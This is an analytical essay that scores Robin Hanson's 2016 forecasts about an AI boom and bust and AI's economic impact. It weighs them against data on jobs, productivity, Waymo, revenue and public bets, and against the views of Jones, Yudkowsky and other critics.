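If a full-time taxi driver gives 80 rides a week, Waymo's cars were doing the work of about 5,000 drivers in February, or roughly 0.1% of the country's employed drivers. A million rides a week would be the work of 12,500 drivers, or 0.3%. Some of those rides would not have happened without Waymo, so the number of drivers displaced is probably smaller. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expected the number of driving jobs to grow by 5.1% between 2024 and 2034.

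Hanson was therefore right about the exception, driverless cars, and so far he has been right that they would not upset the labour market quickly. The number of rides could still multiply many times before 2036, because the cars now work and the remaining obstacles are mostly cost, regulation and the need to prepare each new city. But even if driverless vehicles took over all driving, that would not show whether his third claim was right.

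### What the employment and growth figures show

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Total employment grew by 10.9% between 2015 and 2025, a period that covers most of the first half of Hanson's window, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026).

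These figures rule out mass unemployment caused by AI, but they do not measure job automation. Displaced workers usually find other work, and people who give up looking do not count as unemployed. Much automation also takes over some of the tasks in a job without eliminating the job. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020) finds that most of the change in what American workers did from 2005 to 2015 came from changes within occupations, and much less came from workers moving between occupations.

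The Bureau expects employment to grow by another 3.5% by 2035. But it assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, so its forecast is not independent support for Hanson. The Bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people whom US employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month. The count could be too high or too low. Executives may blame AI for cuts that have more to do with weak sales, while companies that simply stop hiring because of AI add nothing to the total. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. That is more than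 the number of layoffs, but many of those jobs will disappear when the building slows.

The strongest evidence of harm is among young workers, whom a hiring freeze would hurt first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used records from ADP, a large payroll company, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The cause is hard to isolate because interest rates rose and technology hiring slumped at about the same time, although the researchers adjusted for problems at individual firms. The lab published an update in August 2026. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, pointed to it as a sign of difficulty in "certain pockets of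 the labor market".

Furman's example of how this could happen is the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which he once chaired. It had a staff of about 35, and he believes that about ten people with AI could do most of what it did. He had also worked there when he was young, and he thinks that AI, directed by senior economists, could do 95% of that job. It could not do the chair's job, which consists largely of briefing the president, testifying to Congress and persuading people. Furman thinks the difference depends on how much of a job happens at a computer rather than on intelligence or rank, and junior analysts spend more of their day at a computer than the chair does.

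US economic growth has stayed ordinary. Output rose by 2.8% in 2024 and by a little over 2% in 2025, after inflation. Output per hour of work grew by between 2% and 3% in 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. That is an improvement, but productivity growth varies a lot from year to year, and building data centres itself adds to output. These figures show no transformation of the economy, but they do not rule one out by 2036, because big changes in how firms work usually appear in the statistics late.

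### Two readings of the second decade

The economist Charles Jones expects AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he compares production to a chain. A smartphone needs a design, chips, hundreds of other parts, shipping and marketing, and a failure at any point destroys most of its value. When some links are automated, the others become the bottleneck. A current desktop computer is about a hundred million times as powerful as the best computers of the 1970s, but economists are not a hundred million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate.

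Jones formalizes this with a simple model in which output depends on easy and hard tasks, which are poor substitutes for each other. If easy tasks account for a share *s* of the economy and machines make them unlimited and free, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*).

- If *s* is 2%, output rises by about 2%.
- If *s* is 20%, it rises by 25%.
- If *s* is 50%, it doubles.
- If *s* is 90%, it rises tenfold.

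Hanson's third claim therefore depends on how large *s* becomes by 2036. A gain of 25% over ten years would add a little over 2 percentage points to annual growth, which has averaged 2% in the US over the long run. People would notice that, but the economy would still be recognisable. A doubling over the same ten years would require growth of 7% a year, and it would be hard to deny that this had remade the economy. Bottlenecks slow the process, but very broad automation could still prove Hanson's forecast wrong.

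Jones thinks the future will probably fall between business as usual and explosive growth. He notes that electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer did not push US growth above 2% for long, and that factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. But he thinks growth could eventually exceed 5% a year if AI removes nearly all the bottlenecks. His paper was in proof when Anthropic approached him about a job, and he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since the end of June.

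The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the bottlenecks to be overcome much sooner. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributors wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

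AI researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, so replacing them would barely affect output directly. The effect on growth would depend mostly on what the automated researchers could then invent, and how quickly. In the fast scenario, they build better AI, which designs better robots, and within a few years machines can do the physical and social tasks that now hold growth back. In the slow scenario, factories still take years to build, regulators require trials, and customers want to deal with people. Hanson could win even if the forecast for 2027 is exactly right, because the new systems would have only nine years to spread through the world economy.

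Most economists lean towards the view that AI will change the economy slowly. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical economist expected considerable progress in AI but economic growth close to its historical rate. Economists know the history of earlier technologies well, which is a reason to take their view seriously, but none of those technologies could do research on itself.

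### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 on explosive AI-driven growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. At the usual 2% a year, such a rise takes about seven years. Because the rise is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from a recession would not count. The terms also exclude AI systems from the population, in case official statistics ever include them.

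At odds of four to one, MacAskill's side expects a profit only if it thinks the chance of explosive growth is above 20%, and Moll's side only if it thinks the chance is below 20%. The odds therefore fall between the two sides' estimates and are not a joint forecast of 20%.

A win for MacAskill's side would almost certainly refute Hanson's third claim, if the growth came from AI and extended beyond the United States. A win for Moll's side would be much weaker evidence for the claim. Growth of 10% a year would stay below the bet's threshold but still multiply output by 2.6 in a decade. The bet also ends three years before Hanson's window does.

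## Hanson's later views, his bets and his critics

Since 2016 Hanson has repeated his doubts about AI many times, sometimes adding a number or deadline that wasn't in the original post. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, he said human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He saw nothing special in the current boom. He said people had been just as excited in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, each time mainly because of impressive demonstrations. He granted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was an unusually large step, but he thought computing had seen steps that large before.

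Much of his argument concerned how "lumpy" progress is, meaning whether it comes in a few big jumps or many small steps. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If one breakthrough could bring it in any year, the chance is 0.5% a year, or about 2.5% over the next five years, and Hanson accepted that this might justify preparing early. If it takes thousands of small steps, and researchers have taken only half of them in 70 years, the chance of finishing in the next five is close to zero. Hanson believed progress comes in small steps. His evidence was that citations are spread fairly widely across academic papers and that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 onwards.

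Hanson also said that he might change his view if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. Large language models are a plausible example, because one method improved translation, programming and conversation all at once. But they also required years of smaller improvements in chips, data and training, so Hanson could reasonably cite them as evidence for his own view.

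### DeepMind's staff and McCluskey's odds

In late 2019 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, asked speakers at one of its meetings for topics on which the audience could make forecasts. Hanson suggested a 20% fall in DeepMind's staff over the following year. Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, reported this as a prediction. One reader worked out that it meant about 170 people losing their jobs, gave it less than a 15% chance and offered to bet. Hanson replied that he had only proposed a topic, which he had chosen because people could check the answer within a year and because it related to the other things he had talked about.

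DeepMind did not shrink by a fifth in 2020, but this doesn't count against Hanson, since he never gave a probability. Headcount was also an ambiguous measure. Another reader noted that DeepMind might cut its applied staff because Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder who led them, was leaving for Google. Someone else replied that giving up on applications and returning to research is what usually happens in an AI winter.

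Looking about five years ahead, McCluskey gave a 10% probability to a clear decline in AI overall, 40% to clearly no decline and 50% to an ambiguous result. Private investment fell by about a third between 2021 and 2023, but it had almost recovered by 2024, when Nvidia's data-centre sales were 38 times their 2019 level. "Clearly no decline" is the best description, although someone who looked only at private investment could argue for "ambiguous". McCluskey therefore did slightly better than if he had given each outcome a third.

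His narrower guesses had mixed results. He was willing to bet that AI researchers would spend more on computing in 2024 than in 2019, and he would have won easily. He also thought that spending on computing could not keep growing at its recent rate, and that this "almost guarantees slower progress" over the next few years, but the language models of those years proved him wrong. He had bought Nvidia shares in 2017 and 2018 and stopped when they began to look expensive. He agreed with Hanson about the fashion for AI. He expected that many companies were looking for uses of AI without a plan for doing more than simple statistics could, and guessed that this small bubble had already peaked.

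### A boom near its "tail end"

Hanson came closest to dating the bust in *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview that probably predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He said that bursts of interest in AI had come roughly every 30 years, and that the latest was "toward the tail end", or at least past its peak. He was wrong, as Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew nearly thirteenfold in the three years after 2022.

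He drew a rough probability from the earlier booms. If enthusiasts have forecast a great change five times and been wrong each time, the chance that they are right now is perhaps no more than one in five, which he said could still be high enough to deserve attention. The method is weak because it gives nearly the same answer for every boom, including the one that finally brings the change. It is a sensible place to start, but a forecaster then has to look at the technology itself to see whether this boom differs from the others.

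Hanson said that if investors expected AI to transform the economy, they would bid up the prices of the most suitable computers and of the companies likely to own the software, as well as the wages of people with the right skills. In the preceding ten years, he said, technology shares had moved less than in the dot-com boom. Prices have since risen enormously, so the sign he suggested has appeared. But he also said that a 5% chance of Google becoming the pivotal company would be enough to raise its share price substantially, and Furman later made the same point about small chances of enormous gains.

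His other measure is harder for a bubble to distort. He proposed watching for when computers and software earn as much of the world's income as human workers do. To estimate the date, he relied on his earlier projection of several centuries, which was based on 20 years of progress.

### The bet on GPT revenue

Hanson also bet that OpenAI's GPT models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 360 forecasters answered the question *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language models ...* and gave him a 0.1% chance of winning. By January 2025 the question was closed but not yet officially resolved.

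Hanson lost the bet. OpenAI's annual revenue rate was $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024, according to reports cited in *When will OpenAI's revenue run rate exceed $10B?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. The rate reached $3.4 billion by June 2024, according to another Manifold question, *Will OpenAI reach $12B annualized revenue by end of 2025?* If revenue rose evenly between those dates, OpenAI took in about $0.75 billion in the first interval and $0.9 billion in the second. Even with no growth after June, the second half of 2024 would add $1.7 billion. The total is more than $3.3 billion, over three times Hanson's limit, excluding anything earned before August 2023. Some of this money came from products other than the GPT models, but far too little to change the result.

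The bet is much easier to score than the 2016 post because it names a product, a quantity, a threshold and a deadline. Readers can score it without deciding whether language models belong to the boom Hanson wrote about, or whether high interest rates caused a fall in investment.

How much the result reflects on his judgment depends on the odds, which the Metaculus question does not give. Someone who risks *R* dollars to win *W* dollars expects a profit only if the chance of winning is above *R*/(*R* + *W*). If Hanson risked $900 to win $100, he needed a chance above 90%, and losing would count seriously against his judgment. If he risked $100 to win $900, he needed only a chance above 10%, and losing would tell us little. Even if we knew the odds, they would show only the minimum confidence he should have had, because a person who is 90% sure would also accept an even bet, which requires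 only a chance above 50%.

Doubts about OpenAI's revenue were once reasonable. The AI Now Institute (2024) recounts an early event at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never made any revenue and had no plans to. It promised investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn them a return. Dismissing language models was still "more the norm than the exception" in 2022, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026).

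A billion dollars is also only about a hundred-thousandth of one year's world output, so losing this bet does not refute Hanson's claim about the world economy. The loss is stronger evidence against his belief that deep learning had few profitable uses. OpenAI earned $13.1 billion in 2025 alone, according to a comment on the crash bet between Remmelt and Marcus.

### Why new technologies take decades

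By 2025 Hanson was making a different argument. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (Hanson, 2025), he classed AI as a general purpose technology ("GPT"). Steam, electricity and personal computers also had uses across the economy, but each took decades to have a large effect because firms had to reorganise their work and buy or build other things to go with the new machines. A reader added the example of the American interstate highways, which were built in the 1950s and 60s but did not have their full effect on freight until the 1980s and 90s.

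Hanson accepted that millions of people were already paying about $10 a month for language models, but he was concerned with effects large enough to show up in economic growth or in the share of people who work. He also considered a reply from Andrew McAfee, a researcher on technology and business, who expects generative AI to spread faster than steam or electricity because it is delivered over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson answered that getting economic value out of AI takes far more than that, and many firms had found it hard.

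The argument about reorganisation is good, and it fits the surveys in which most companies use AI but few report higher profits. The argument about timing is weaker. Hanson wrote that since 1900 the stock market and enthusiasm for automation had boomed and busted together, with the stock booms ending around 1929, 1973 and 2000 "and soon". Three cases are very few, and the history of AI doesn't match them well. The expert systems bust began in the late 1980s, more than a decade before the dot-com crash, and AI was still in its second winter when internet shares began to rise. Hanson's accounts also differ on when the booms happened, as he included one in the 1910s on the podcast but not in the list he gave AI Impacts.

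As in 2016, Hanson expected the boom to end soon and any great economic change to take decades. He still relied more on the record of earlier booms than on the details of the technology, which he said he was no longer following as closely. He had already listed reorganisation as an obstacle in 2016. But he had dropped the claim that deep learning is worthwhile mainly on rare, large problems, which doesn't fit a technology with uses across the whole economy. He didn't discuss the change in the 2025 post.

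Hanson's timing for the bust has also changed. In 2016 he expected it soon, around 2022 it seemed to him to have begun, and in 2025 he again expected it soon.

### Objections from his readers

Several readers told Hanson that AI differs from earlier general purpose technologies. One said, from personal experience, that AI was improving at least five times as fast as the internet had in the 1990s. Hanson replied that the rate that matters is how fast people use AI to change big parts of the economy. When another reader said that AI would soon be a cheap substitute for human brains, he answered that people had promised the same in every earlier automation boom. His answer doesn't address what the machines can now do, though it is a fair point about past promises.

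The most important objection was that AI, unlike earlier technologies, could do much of the reorganising itself. An electric motor never helped to redesign a factory, but a language model can already rewrite a company's software and draft its new procedures. Hanson replied that AI systems "aren't remotely up to the task" and would not be anytime soon. That forecast about capability is already less secure than when he made it. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert 2026) cites estimates by METR, a group that tests AI systems, that the length of task these systems can complete is doubling every three months. But these tasks are unusually well defined, and reorganising a firm also means persuading managers to give up staff and budgets, which better software does not make them more willing to do.

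Another reader invited Hanson to bet on unemployment or the economic impact of AI by the end of the decade. He said he would bet that they "won't go far out of the usual ranges". His prediction has held so far, with unemployment at 4.0%. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, whose own study found job losses among young workers, said in August 2026 that there was still no sign of job destruction across the economy.

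The offer is too vague to settle. American unemployment has ranged from 2.5% to nearly 15% since 1948, so a rise to 10% would be a disaster but arguably still within the usual range. The share of adults who work or look for work would be a better measure, because it has stayed between 58% and 67% since the 1940s, according to a comment on Schubert's essay. Hanson's offer would need terms like those of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, which have one statistic, one threshold and one closing date.

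### Yudkowsky and the other critics

Hardly anyone has assessed the accuracy of the 2016 post. McCluskey came closest, but he was responding to Hanson's general view that the boom resembled earlier ones. Most critics focus on Hanson's 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who then shared the Overcoming Bias blog with him. Yudkowsky thought that an AI might improve itself so quickly that a single project would overtake the world before anyone could respond, a scenario known as "foom". Hanson expected slower progress, spread across many organisations.

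Yudkowsky believes that events have supported his view over Hanson's. In a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he wrote of people who were "taken in by Hanson's arguments in 2008" and then surprised by AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes. Christiano found this frustrating. He said that AlphaGo had not surprised him much and that GPT-3 was closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. He added that nobody could tell who had been surprised unless people stated their predictions beforehand.

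The two men then did so. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky did better on that question. Hanson had no part in it.

Hanson's record in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky is mixed. Much as he expected, no single project has pulled far ahead of the others, and progress has required vast spending by several competing companies. One of his readers wrote in 2025 that ordinary economics had described the course of AI better than Yudkowsky's special theories. But Hanson also told AI Impacts that intelligence consists mostly of many tools that are not fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones. The success of large language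 models is strong evidence against that view.

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky made another criticism of AI sceptics in general that applies well to Hanson. A sceptic who says every year that something will not happen within ten years will be right in most years, because it can arrive in only one of them. If the sceptic is still saying so two years before it arrives, the earlier correct forecasts were not evidence of foresight. Likewise, if someone keeps forecasting a bust, eventually being right is not evidence of foresight.

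Recent essays on the track records of AI sceptics mostly leave Hanson out. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews says that he himself was plainly wrong to dismiss worries about AI in 2015. He blames his own trust in mainstream institutions to notice a great change coming, and a prejudice against speculation about the future. Hanson, who had just written a book about simulated brains, had neither fault. His mistakes came from relying too heavily on the history of past booms.

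Schubert argues that revenue is now the most direct evidence that AI will become a large share of the economy within a decade, and that anyone who expects growth to slow dramatically has the burden of proof. This is close to Hanson's revenue test from 2016. A commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, objected that a trend proves nothing without an explanation of what causes it and why it should last. Useful but limited AI could also earn a lot of money. Bouchard is right that the revenue chart alone can't settle the question. Hanson's list of past booms can't settle it either, because it doesn't identify a cause that would make this one end on schedule.

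### Impact and capability

Hanson's defenders can say that he was forecasting economic impact, and that critics who cite AI's successes in Go, proteins or mathematics are disputing a claim he never made. Many economists today also distinguish AI's capabilities from its economic impact. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, write that an explosion of capabilities is already under way, yet they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Moll has bet $40,000 of his own money on a similar view. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends treating AI as a normal technology whose effects depend on slow adaptation, unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, changes that.

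The defence works only for the two-decade claim. Hanson's 2016 test was about jobs and income, and an AI can prove a famous theorem without changing how a hospital or a building site runs. His claim that deep learning pays only on large problems and his bet on GPT revenue were both about economic value, and both failed. His bust forecast was about investment, which has boomed. He also made forecasts about capability, including that human-level AI was a century or more away.

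Moll and Imas accept the argument for slow spread but don't share Hanson's expectations. Their baseline is growth of 4% to 5% a year, which they call "already massive". At 4.5%, output would be 55% higher after ten years, compared with 22% at the usual 2%. The world economy would probably still be recognisable in 2036, as Hanson forecast in 2016, but he might well lose a bet that growth would stay within its usual range.
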